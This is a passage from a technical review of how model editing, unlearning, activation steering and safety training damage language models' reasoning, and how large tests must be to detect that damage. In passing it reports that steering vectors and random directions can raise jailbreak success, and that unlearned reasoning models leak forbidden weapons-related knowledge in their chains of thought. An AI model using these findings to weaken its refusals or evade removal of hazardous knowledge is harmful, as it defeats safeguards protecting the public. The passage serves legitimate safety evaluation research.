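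The order in which abilities decline is also hard to observe because scores collapse abruptly. Mistral kept 99% of its GSM8K score after 50 MEMIT edits but only 4% after 100. Any stage at which only reasoning had declined would fall between these two measurements. Newer studies don't fill this gap. Liu and colleagues tested GSM8K alongside three shorter tasks, but only every 1,000 edits at first and every 5,000 later.

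The written answers give some idea of what goes wrong in between. In one GSM8K problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The unedited Llama correctly added 60, 180 and 126 to get 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, it still calculated 180 and 126 correctly but left out the first month and answered 306. After 100 edits, it stopped at 126. The edits disrupted the model's plan for solving the problem but not its arithmetic, which is the opposite of what happened when researchers removed single layers or applied the curvature edit. This is only one problem, but it suggests that editing doesn't necessarily damage calculation first.

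### Collapse after a single edit

A single edit can ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied thousands of edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and counted a copy as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. The unedited models had perplexities of 37 to 68. Single edits with ROME collapsed 77 copies of GPT-2-XL, 85 of GPT-J and 21 of Llama-2-7B. In the worst Llama case, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68% to 0.1%, and the model did no better than guessing on two multiple-choice tests.

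Locality, a common check on edits, can miss such a collapse. It measures whether an edited model gives the same answers as before to a sample of unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2-XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model had a perfect locality score and a perplexity of 6,275. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto. That model scored zero on locality, but its perplexity and its accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, did not change.

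These collapses are weak evidence about reasoning because they destroyed every ability that Yang and colleagues measured, and the weights changed far more in the collapsed Llama than in a stable one. In the two GPT models, the edits that caused collapse usually had a single common word at the start of the prompt as their subject. In Llama, the subject was often a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." The 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues cites research that traces ROME's failures to its use of two different versions of the key. The collapses therefore seem to come from a flaw in ROME, and explaining them doesn't require a small disturbance to grow over many steps.

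Smaller amounts of damage are more informative. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 100, far below the threshold for collapse. But its accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions with short factual answers, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%.

| Llama-2-7B after 107 MEMIT edits | Retention |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (short factual answers) | 6% |
| Four MMLU subjects, above chance | 28% |
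| SQuAD2.0 (answers from a passage) | 34% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending), above chance | 70% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 72% |
| PIQA, above chance | 73% |

Factual answers suffered most, which makes sense for a method that rewrites the matrices where models are thought to store facts. This also agrees with the quantization studies in which free recall failed early. Yang and colleagues included no multi-step test, so we can't compare the damage to factual answers with the damage to mathematics. Both papers by Xu and colleagues, which cover summarization, sentiment, inference and question answering, also lack a multi-step test.

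The two studies of Llama-2-7B also disagree about which method is safer. Li and colleagues found that 100 ROME edits destroyed the model, while 100 MEMIT edits did little harm to its MMLU score. Yang and colleagues found that 107 ordinary ROME edits did almost no harm, while MEMIT did great harm. Both studies drew their edits from the same collection, CounterFact, so the choice of facts or the software settings must matter greatly. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of perturbation size. A harmless result can also mean that the edits failed. MEMIT did not damage GPT-2-XL on a set of especially risky edits, but only 23 of the 107 edits took effect.

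### How unlearning changes a model

Most unlearning methods continue training on two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge that engineers want to remove, and the retain set stands for everything else. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the general objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ rewards forgetting, $\ell_r$ penalizes changes on the retain set $D_r$, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

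The simplest gradient-based method reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the model assigns lower probabilities to the words in those texts. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a more elaborate version, adapts a technique for training models on people's preferences by treating each forget text as a rejected answer.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations at one layer. It draws a random vector $u$ and trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces activations close to a multiple of $u$, while other text produces the same activations as before. If $M_\theta(x)$ is the activation on text $x$ and $\theta_o$ stands for the original weights, then

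$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\,\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\,\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_o}(x)\|^2.$$

The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector. When the subject comes up, later layers receive a vector with no useful information about it.

The loss $\ell_r$ directly protects only text that resembles the retain set. If that set consists of ordinary prose, the activations during a long mathematical solution can drift without increasing $\ell_r$. Unlearning might then harm chains of thought because the retain set lacks similar text, even if each reasoning step were no more fragile than a recalled fact.

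### Unlearning in reasoning models

Wang and colleagues tested the unlearning methods RMU and NPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. The forget set came from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Both methods substantially lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and NPO lowered it to zero on all three.

The mathematics results show a side effect of unlearning, since competition problems have nothing to do with weapons. GPQA-Diamond is weaker evidence, because its biology and chemistry questions may overlap with the forgotten material. The score of zero on it after NPO is far below chance, so the model must have stopped giving valid answers. RMU did less damage and is the more relevant case.

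Even the RMU result doesn't show that multi-step reasoning amplifies perturbations. Wang and colleagues compare the drop in mathematics performance with accuracy on the WMDP questions, which RMU was designed to lower. To show that performance fell more on long problems than on short ones, they would also need to test short questions about unrelated subjects, such as history or law.

Their main concern was that, after RMU, a reasoning model can give a wrong final answer about the forbidden subject while its chain of thought still contains the relevant knowledge. A judge model classified 19.7% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's WMDP chains as leaks of this kind. Forcing the model to skip its reasoning or penalizing words such as "wait" did not reliably prevent them.

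Wang and colleagues therefore developed R²MU, which extends RMU by pushing the activations of reasoning steps about the forbidden subject toward random vectors and keeping the activations on worked reasoning examples close to the original ones. They report that R²MU removes the sensitive reasoning and preserves the model's general reasoning ability. If so, much of the harm from RMU was avoidable and came from what the retain set left out. However, the reasoning examples that R²MU protects are mathematical, so AIME and MATH-500 partly test material that the training protected directly, and long problems in planning or law would be a harder test.

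A later paper, *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026), found severe damage in models treated with R²MU. The models had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the fictional authors in a benchmark. When asked about a forgotten author, R²MU models collapsed on 95–100% of the prompts. One model, asked what had inspired such an author, repeated fragments of text, never closed its chain of thought and gave no answer.

This collapse occurred on the subject that R²MU targets. The method trains the model to produce meaningless activations at each step of reasoning about a forgotten author, so incoherent reasoning about that author is close to the intended result. The incoherence would be a serious fault in a product, where a user would expect a refusal, but it isn't evidence that small perturbations grow over many steps. The benchmark consists of questions about authors, so we can't use the 95% figure to predict how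 the same models would do on an unrelated arithmetic problem. The finding is compatible with Wang and colleagues' claim that R²MU preserves mathematical ability.

Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, does not change the model's weights. While the model reasons, a small classifier checks each sentence for forbidden information. At the first leak, the software deletes the rest of the chain, inserts a trained vector that steers the model toward a refusal, and lets the model continue from there. REDaCT caused no collapses on the authors the model was meant to forget. On other subjects, the model computes exactly what it did before unless the classifier mistakes a harmless sentence for a leak. Longer solutions contain more sentences that the classifier could misjudge, so even this method could interrupt multi-step problems more often than short ones.

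## Does the pattern hold for steering and safety training?

Steering and safety training aim to change how a model behaves, such as how readily it refuses, without changing its abilities. The two methods affect later reasoning steps in different ways, and how steering affects them depends on where and how often the software adds the steering vector.

### A push at every token, or only one

The strength of a steering vector $v$ can differ from one token $t$ to the next, so the formula for steering at layer $\ell$ becomes

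$$h_{\ell,t} \rightarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha_t\,v.$$

A steering vector is usually computed from contrasting examples. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) ran a model on multiple-choice questions, each paired once with an answer that showed a trait such as sycophancy and once with an answer that didn't. The vector for that trait is the average difference between the two sets of activations.

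Most steering studies perturb every token with the same strength, which disturbs each step of a solution directly, so the damage can compound. Perturbing a single token, usually the last one of the prompt, can affect later steps only through the key-value cache and the generated text, and the damage doesn't necessarily grow with the number of steps.

The choice of layer also matters, because only the layers after $\ell$ compute keys and values from the altered stream. A single push after the last layer therefore adds nothing to the cache and can only change which token the model writes next.

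### Strengthening refusals

An early study, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse more unsafe requests. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, plus a remainder. The researchers looked at the features that were active while Phi-3 refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose the one that raised refusals most reliably. They then held this feature at a constant value $c$. If its natural value at token $t$ is $a_t$ and its direction is $d$, this amounts to steering with a strength that varies from token to token:

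$$h_t \rightarrow h_t + (c - a_t)\,d.$$

With $c = 10$, refusals of unsafe requests on one test rose from 58% to 91%, but accuracy fell on tests unrelated to safety.

| Model and setting | MMLU | GSM8K | MMLU retention, above chance | GSM8K retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, $c = 10$ | 68.8 → 58.6 | 82.5 → 70.0 | 77% | 85% |
| Phi-3 Mini, $c = 12$ | 68.8 → 36.0 | 82.5 → 35.6 | 25% | 43% |
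| Llama-3.1-8B, $c = 2.5$ | 68.0 → 59.1 | 78.9 → 60.7 | 79% | 77% |

GSM8K lost more points than MMLU in every row, but after correction for guessing, Phi-3 kept a smaller share of its MMLU score than of its GSM8K score. On the log-odds scale, Phi-3's GSM8K score fell more than its MMLU score at $c = 10$ (−0.70 against −0.55) and about equally at $c = 12$. Llama's GSM8K score fell clearly more than its MMLU score (−0.88 against −0.48). Only the Llama result leans toward amplification, and even there Llama kept about the same share of its score on both tests.

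O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals do not explain the losses. On MMLU, the steered Phi-3 picked option C far more often than any other, so part of its apparent loss of knowledge was a bias toward that letter. Using a system prompt that told the model to consider safety, instead of steering it, raised refusals on the refusal test only to 70% but left scores at 68.0% on MMLU and 83.5% on GSM8K.

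### Four tests on the same steered models

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, August 2026) provides the most useful comparison. Li and Kasneci steered three models toward and away from corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness by adding a steering vector at every token. They then tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K, TriviaQA and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The table gives the change in points, averaged over the three traits, for the settings with the clearest losses.

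| Model and direction | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, toward the trait | −1.6 | −6.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, away from the trait | −1.4 | −3.0 | +0.5 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, away from the trait | +0.2 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −6.9 |

The first row shows the expected pattern. Llama lost 5.6 to 6.8 points on GSM8K, depending on the trait, and 0.8 to 2.2 on MMLU, while its TriviaQA score did not fall. If the test used all 1,319 GSM8K problems, each GSM8K drop is at least 3.5 times its standard error. Guessing does not explain the gap between GSM8K and MMLU, since Llama kept 93% of its score on GSM8K and 96% of its above-chance score on MMLU. The gap is wider in log-odds (−0.37 for GSM8K against −0.09 for MMLU). Because TriviaQA requires a written answer, this is also one of the few results in which multi-step arithmetic declined but free recall did not.

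In the other two rows, the largest drop in points was on TriviaQA. The 14-billion-weight model lost 3.7 to 9.5 points on it, while its MMLU score stayed level. Some of this reversal comes from the different starting scores. In log-odds, that model's average losses on TriviaQA and GSM8K were almost identical (−0.28 and −0.27), and the smaller Qwen lost slightly more on GSM8K. Both tests require the model to produce the answer itself, so for the Qwen models, the contrast between GSM8K and MMLU seems to come more from format than from the number of steps.

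Llama does not always show the pattern either. Steering it away from the same traits lowered its MMLU score by 3.9 to 4.5 points and its GSM8K score by 3.3 to 4.9. Reversing a vector's sign does not change its length, so the size of the perturbation cannot explain why GSM8K scores fell much more than MMLU scores when the model was steered toward the traits, but about equally when it was steered away.

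Tests on MMLU and TriviaQA alone would have shown almost no damage to the first of these Llama models. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* covers six models with 3 to 32 billion weights, but those two are the only general-ability benchmarks it cites, and they cannot show whether its steering vectors damaged long calculations. This does not affect its central finding that steering can greatly change how often attempts to bypass a model's refusals succeed.

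### Reasoning models steered once

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) steers three reasoning models to make both their chains of thought and their answers safer. For each of twenty safety principles, it computes a direction from the average activation on unsafe examples to the average on safe ones. At the end of the prompt, it adds every direction for which the current activation is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one. The models then write without further steering.

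| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | MMLU | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.6 → 38.4 | 74.5 → 75.2 | 37.6 → 35.1 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.4 → 90.4 | 73.4 → 77.0 | 55.5 → 50.6 | −1.8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 88.8 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 57.4 | 29.5 → 21.3 | −8.6 |

The two DeepSeek models got slightly better at GSM8K. The smaller one lost 15.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, which also tests reasoning, so its reasoning scores did not all move in the same direction. MiMo lost 13.3 points on GSM8K, but its MMLU score fell from just above the guessing rate to below it, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. All three models kept at least as large a share of their GSM8K score as of their above-chance MMLU score.

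This is roughly what one would expect from a single push, but the experiment is an odd test of the idea. The push was large, since each active direction added a vector twice as long as the activation. It also came after the last layer. If the software works as described, the push could directly affect only the first token of the reply, and every later difference followed from that token. The 15-point drop would then mean that changing the first token did systematic harm, whereas token changes caused by rounding help about as often as they hurt.

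Answer length may also have affected the scores. The safety experiments limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and the 7B model's GSM8K answers averaged about 1,900 tokens in the quantization study described earlier. If the same limit applied to GSM8K here, many chains were cut off before reaching an answer. An opening that made the model more concise could then raise its score without improving its arithmetic.

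Repeating the push made the results worse. Li and colleagues also added the vector at the first two, four or eight tokens of the reply, shrinking it by a tenth each time, so eight pushes added up to about 5.7 times the original. In the 1.5B model, the safety benefit shrank with each extension and had vanished at eight. In the 7B model, the researchers read the output from eight pushes and found it repetitive or off topic. The automatic judge had still given it very good safety scores because it contained nothing harmful. These comparisons used only 20 prompts per setting and no mathematics, so they show that a longer push can ruin the text, but not whether it hurts long problems more than short ones.

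### When the short test falls

Honesty steering is a clear counterexample to the idea that perturbations barely affect scores on short tests. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts telling it to hide its mistakes, then used steering to restore honest answers. One of their methods lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.2% to 65.8%, keeping 71% of the original margin above chance. MMLU was more sensitive than their other two benchmarks, AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended requests, and MT-Bench, a set of short conversations that includes some reasoning.

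Surprisingly, this was one of the selective methods, designed to leave honest text alone. It measures how far each token's activation $h$ extends along the honesty direction, $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$, and intervenes only when $\rho$ is below a boundary $m$. It then moves the activation all the way to a target $s$, while a second selective method pushes in proportion to the distance from the boundary:

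$$h \rightarrow h + (s-\rho)\,\hat{v} \qquad\text{or}\qquad h \rightarrow h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat{v}.$$

Suppose the boundary is 0, the target is 10, and a harmless token sits at −0.1. The first method pushes it by 10.1. The second, proportional method pushes it by 0.8 at the strength of 4 used for honesty. In Llama, the activations on ordinary exam questions lay near or below the boundary, so the first method gave them large, unnecessary pushes. MMLU was 78.9% with the proportional method, while pushing every token by the same amount lowered MMLU by about 13 points.

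The perturbation was large, with a target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest activation. Herbster and colleagues also ran no mathematics test, so GSM8K scores might have fallen even further. The result refutes the claim that steering spares multiple-choice knowledge, but it does not show that knowledge is more fragile than multi-step reasoning.

The same study has some evidence of harm that builds up over a long text. Steering Llama toward compassion with a uniform push made its replies less coherent over a ten-turn conversation. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%, but it stayed low with the proportional method. The uniform push acts on each new reply, and the model also reads its own earlier repetitive text, so the experiment cannot separate these two possible causes of the rise.

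### Direction, size and the missing control

Adding the same vector to a model's activations at every token of a long solution does not necessarily harm its reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of several models and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer, rewarding correct solutions. The vectors raised mathematics scores to about the level reached by reinforcement learning on all the weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, the vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.0016% of the number of weights. They are trained to improve mathematics, so they are not perturbations, but they show that the direction of a change to the activations matters as well as its size.

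The role of direction in steering's safety side effects is well measured. Refusals depend heavily on one direction in the activations, and Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured the angle between that direction and each of their trait vectors. In five of their six models, this angle explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the success of one common attack. Nobody seems to have measured how the loss of accuracy on GSM8K varies with a vector's angle to a direction that matters for arithmetic.

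The simplest control would be to steer with a random vector of the same length, which in 4,096 dimensions would be almost perpendicular to the chosen vector, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. If this lowered GSM8K scores as much as the honesty or power-seeking vector did, the loss would come from disturbance in general, whereas little or no drop would mean it came from the chosen vector's particular effect. None of the capability results above, from the Phi-3 study to the honesty steering study, include this control.

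Some experiments come close to testing a random direction. O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature linked to Western philosophy, and accuracy sometimes fell further than it did with the refusal feature. That rules out a special conflict between refusing and reasoning, but the philosophy feature is not a random direction. Amplifying it made Phi-3 bring up philosophy in unrelated answers and invent facts, which could lower accuracy by itself.

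Li and Kasneci removed from each trait's steering vector the component that made the model easier to attack, then scaled the remainder back to the original length. In Llama, this cut the average attack success rate from 12.5% to 2.3%, close to the 1.5% without steering. The loss on GSM8K stayed about the same, at 6.7 points compared with 6.1 before. So the damage to Llama's mathematics comes mostly from something other than what weakens its refusals. The cause could be another specific component or simply the vector's length.

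Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering a model in random directions can make it comply with harmful requests. However, a refusal is a short decision, and we have no comparable measurement of how much a random perturbation reduces accuracy per step of a calculation.

### The safety tax

Safety training changes the weights, so it acts at every token, like a constant push. In *Safety Tax* (March 2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues named its side effect, a loss of reasoning accuracy. They trained a reasoning model further on safe responses to harmful requests, using two datasets. SafeChain, an existing dataset, contains a long chain of thought before each answer. The other contains brief refusals, each preceded by a short fixed thought that the model should not answer. Average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 7.09 points with SafeChain and by 30.91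 points with the short refusals.

The short refusals removed far more of the harmful behaviour than the other version did, so some of the larger loss may result from that stronger effect. The average covers competition mathematics and graduate-level science but not simple recall. A drop of 31 points is severe, but without a short test on the same model, it could reflect damage to everything the model does.

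Later work suggests that much of the cost is avoidable. Low-rank fine-tuning, known as LoRA, freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains only a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the correction can respond to only eight directions of the input. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used low-rank corrections to train reasoning models on refusals. The models became about as safe as models with all their weights trained, and they kept most of their reasoning ability. A model can therefore learn to refuse without losing 31 points, even when the training answers are refusals.

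Another remedy is to change the training data. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs the model to refuse harmful requests, then trains it on the safe chains of thought it generates. The paper reports large gains in safety with little loss of reasoning ability.

The mathematics of training shows why a model's own text should disturb it less. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the training text continues with token $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of token $i$ is

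$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y,\\ p_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A token the model expected with 90% probability receives a pull of 0.1, and one it gave 2% receives a pull of 0.98. If the text were an unfiltered sample from the model, token $i$ would be the target with probability $p_i$, and its average pull would be $p_i(p_i-1) + (1-p_i)p_i = 0$. Selecting only safe responses restores some average pull, but mainly at the points that decide whether a response is safe. A refusal in someone else's style also pulls on the wording, length and layout of the reasoning.

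### Disturbed internals or shorter answers

The safety tax has two possible causes. Safety training may have disturbed the weights that carry out each step, as quantization does, or it may have taught the model to think only briefly before answering. In the second case, the model could still be able to do every step of a competition problem but no longer write the steps down. Only the first cause would be a case of small internal damage growing over a chain of reasoning steps.

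The gap between SafeChain and short refusals could come from a learned habit of brevity or from a larger disturbance to the weights. SafeChain's examples show long reasoning and short refusals show almost none, but short refusals in an unfamiliar style also cause larger weight updates, so the disturbance was probably larger too. The remedies don't separate these explanations either. Low-rank training limits the disturbance, but it may also confine the habit of brevity to harmful requests. Safety examples generated by the model itself are both closer to its normal output and longer, so they could reduce either effect.

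The two causes can produce the same score. Suppose the original model solves its problems in about 20 steps. If training makes it skip the reasoning on a third of the problems and fail all of those, it retains 67% of its accuracy. It also retains 67% if training instead lowers the accuracy of every step by 2%. In the first case, the answers it still works out in full should be as good as the original model's answers to the same problems. In the second, they should be worse, and the extra errors should appear throughout the working.

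A more direct test is to give both models the same opening of a correct solution and let them continue. If the safety-trained model has only learned to stop early, a few sentences of reasoning may be enough to make it continue, and it should then do nearly as well as the original. This seems plausible because Herbster and colleagues cite research showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If safety training has made individual reasoning steps less reliable, the model will still make more mistakes than the original. Asking for only the next step after a correct partial solution would measure this without letting errors accumulate.

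Training on different data could also help show whether the loss in mathematical ability comes from learning to answer briefly or from the disturbance to the weights. One copy of the model would learn from short answers to harmless questions, with no refusals, and another from long, carefully reasoned refusals, with the training adjusted so that the weights of both move by the same amount. If only the first copy gets worse at mathematics, brevity is the cause. If both get worse by about the same amount, the disturbance to the weights is the better explanation.

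## Can multi-step tests give early warning of damage from safety interventions?

Engineers who steer a model or train it to refuse must choose how strongly to intervene, and stronger interventions usually do more damage. An early indicator is a test that reveals this damage while it is still small. As the intervention gets stronger, the test score should change before other abilities decline. The score should also stay stable when there is no damage, and it should predict losses that matter to the model's users.

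Multi-step scores are only sometimes the first to fall. Among the clearest losses Li and Kasneci found from steering, Llama's largest was on GSM8K, but two Qwen models lost most on TriviaQA. Quantization also gives mixed results. Zhou and colleagues list 25 combinations of a model and a 3-bit method, scored above chance. Reasoning tests lost the largest share in 15 and knowledge tests in the other 10. In nine of those 10, however, reasoning fell to within about two points of knowledge, so a tester who watched only reasoning would still have noticed the damage. Not all of these reasoning tests require a long written chain of reasoning.

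Larger tests give much more stable scores. Rounding differences alone gave one model's AIME score a standard deviation of nine points, so a single run of 30 problems is too noisy to give early warning. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 problems, then repeated the run in four ways that should make no difference, such as using another type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores on individual problems changed, but overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points.

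The evidence is weakest on whether multi-step tests can predict damage. To test this, researchers would have to apply an intervention at increasing strengths and check whether a drop in multi-step scores at low strength predicts losses on other tasks at higher strength. None of the steering or safety-training studies does this.

### The most revealing length

Almost any model passes a one-step test, and almost any model fails a test with thousands of steps, so a small loss of step accuracy shows up best somewhere in between. Let $p$ be the original model's step accuracy and $q$ the perturbed model's. (In the three-state model, $q$ stood for an error rate.) Under the product formula, the gap between their success rates is $p^n - q^n$. The gap is largest where its derivative is zero, at $p^n \ln p = q^n \ln q$, which gives

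$$n^* = \frac{\ln(\ln q/\ln p)}{\ln(p/q)}.$$

For step accuracies of 0.999 and 0.995, the best length is about 400 steps.

| Steps | Original | Perturbed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 3.9 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 17.3 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 36.7% | 45.2 |
| 400 | 67.0% | 13.5% | 53.6 |
| 800 | 44.9% | 1.8% | 43.1 |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 0.0% | 13.5 |

A tester rarely knows the step accuracies or even the number of steps, but the original model's success rate is a usable substitute. Write $c = \ln q/\ln p$, which is roughly the factor by which the perturbation multiplies the error rate. At the best length, the original model succeeds with probability

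$$p^{n^*} = c^{-1/(c-1)}.$$

The score falls most when the original model's success rate is 67% if errors at each step become five times as common, 50% if they double and 39% if they rise by a tenth. Problems that the original model solves 40–70% of the time are therefore the most revealing. Tests that it nearly always passes show much less of the damage. If errors double, a score of 95% falls by less than 5 points, while a score of 50% falls by 25.

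Testers need fewer problems when the problems are long, but no less computation. With the step accuracies above, 100 problems of 400 steps should separate the original model from the perturbed one by about nine standard errors. If the same 40,000 steps were tested separately, each following correct earlier steps, the original model should make about 40 errors and the perturbed one about 200, which is a difference of about ten standard errors. Testing single steps would therefore work slightly better if the product formula held exactly.

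Recovery is the main reason to test whole chains. If a model repairs most of its mistakes, fewer of them ruin the answer, and the best test is longer. In the three-state model, with a 3% chance of an error at each step, doubling the error rate is most visible at about 23 steps if the model never repairs anything, and at about 136 steps with the recovery rate used earlier ($r = 0.25$). A perturbation could instead lower recovery from 0.25 to 0.10, which no number of single-step problems would reveal. The gap between the original and perturbed models is then largest near 140 steps, where 48% of the original model's runs and 25% of the perturbed model's are free of error.

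### How many problems and how many runs

A one-sided test, which checks only for falls, needs a standard error of at most 1.2 points to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall with a 5% false alarm rate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of noise. Problems differ in difficulty, so another set of problems would give another score. A model that samples its answers may also solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let $V$ be the variance of the success probability across problems, and $L$ the average variance of a single answer to a given problem. With $N$ problems and $K$ answers to each, an unpaired comparison of models $A$ and $B$ has the squared standard error

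$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_A + V_B + \frac{L_A + L_B}{K}\right).$$

An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of problems. A paired comparison subtracts the scores problem by problem, which replaces $V_A + V_B$ with $V_{A-B}$, the variance of the difference in success probability. $V_{A-B}$ is usually much smaller than the sum because the same problems tend to be hard for both models.

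In one of Miller's examples, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $V$ is 1/12 and $L$ is 1/6 for each model. With those values, a three-point fall has these requirements:

| | 30 problems | 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, one unpaired run | 12.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error, one paired run | 10.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Runs needed, unpaired | No number is enough | No number is enough |
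| Runs needed, paired, same fall on every problem | 77 | 3 |
| Runs needed, paired, fall varies by 10 points | No number is enough | 3 |

In the last row, the size of the fall has a standard deviation of 10 points across problems. Thirty problems are then too few to show that a model has got worse at mathematics in general, however many times they are run, though repeated runs can still show that it has got worse at those 30. With 1,000 problems, the unpaired comparison falls just short of the target, with a 75% chance of detection even after unlimited runs. The paired comparison reaches the target with three runs of each model.

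Real benchmarks show similar gains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that an unpaired comparison of typical models on HumanEval's 164 problems can detect a difference as small as about 11 points. Pairing the comparison and averaging over repeated answers together lower this to 2–4 points. On MATH-500, the noise from the choice of problems was typically less than half the noise from sampling answers, so repeated runs help a lot.

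A tester with time for only one run can look at the answers that changed. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of McNemar's test from 1947, which counts only the problems that one model solved and the other failed. If the perturbed model is no worse, each of these problems is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Suppose 150 of 1,000 answers change, 90 from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. The score has fallen by three points, and at least 90 losses would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the scores were 50% and 47%, an unpaired comparison would give a probability of 9%, which is weak evidence of damage.

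The number of problems needed to detect a fall in accuracy grows with the share of answers that change. A three-point fall takes about 690 problems to detect if 10% of answers change and 1,370 if 20% do. Dutta and colleagues found that 12–30% of answers changed on GSM8K. At those rates, detecting a three-point fall would take between 820 and 2,060 problems, so one pass through GSM8K's 1,319 test problems will not always be enough.

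Kübler and colleagues also point out that questions whose result never changes use compute without adding information. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on 12,032 exam questions at a low temperature and dropped the questions it always solved or always failed. This removed nearly half of the test but kept 86–89% of the answers that changed under two kinds of quantization.

Even a well-powered test raises false alarms. If 10 of 100 interventions cause damage, a test with the error rates above will catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 4 or 5 of the harmless ones, so about a third of its alarms will be false. Retesting the flagged interventions on fresh problems would remove nearly all of the false alarms.

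### Signals that cost less

A full multi-step test can take millions of tokens. Several measurements that need less compute might give the same warning, and most of the evidence about them comes from studies of quantization.

Perplexity can reveal when a model has collapsed. Yang and colleagues edited three models to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities ranging from the original level to about 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity generally scored worse on other tasks. Measuring perplexity on 50 sentences was nearly as informative as using larger samples. They recommend it only for detecting drastic changes. It can miss smaller ones because gains on some tokens offset losses on others.

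KL divergence does not have that flaw, but it also works poorly when the damage is small. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 69 quantized versions of two models and compared it with each version's average score on benchmarks that included coding, mathematics and instruction following. If KL divergence were a useful signal, its rank correlation with those scores would be close to −1.

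| Rank correlation of KL divergence with average score | Qwen3.6-35B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Clearly degraded versions | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Versions close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |

Perplexity and the share of matching top tokens failed in the same way among versions close to the original. This follows partly from the group's definition, because Nikolić and colleagues set its boundary where the correlation stopped being statistically significant. The groups are also small (17 and 16 versions), and the true scores within each may differ by less than the benchmark noise, in which case no signal could rank the versions.

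*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports that, across seven models, accuracy falls roughly in proportion to KL divergence when both changes are small. The two findings are compatible because a proportional loss becomes too small to measure as the divergence approaches zero.

Nikolić and colleagues also offer a better explanation than noise. If a share $m$ of the answers changes between right and wrong, and a fraction $f$ of those changes are improvements, then

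$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + m\,(2f-1).$$

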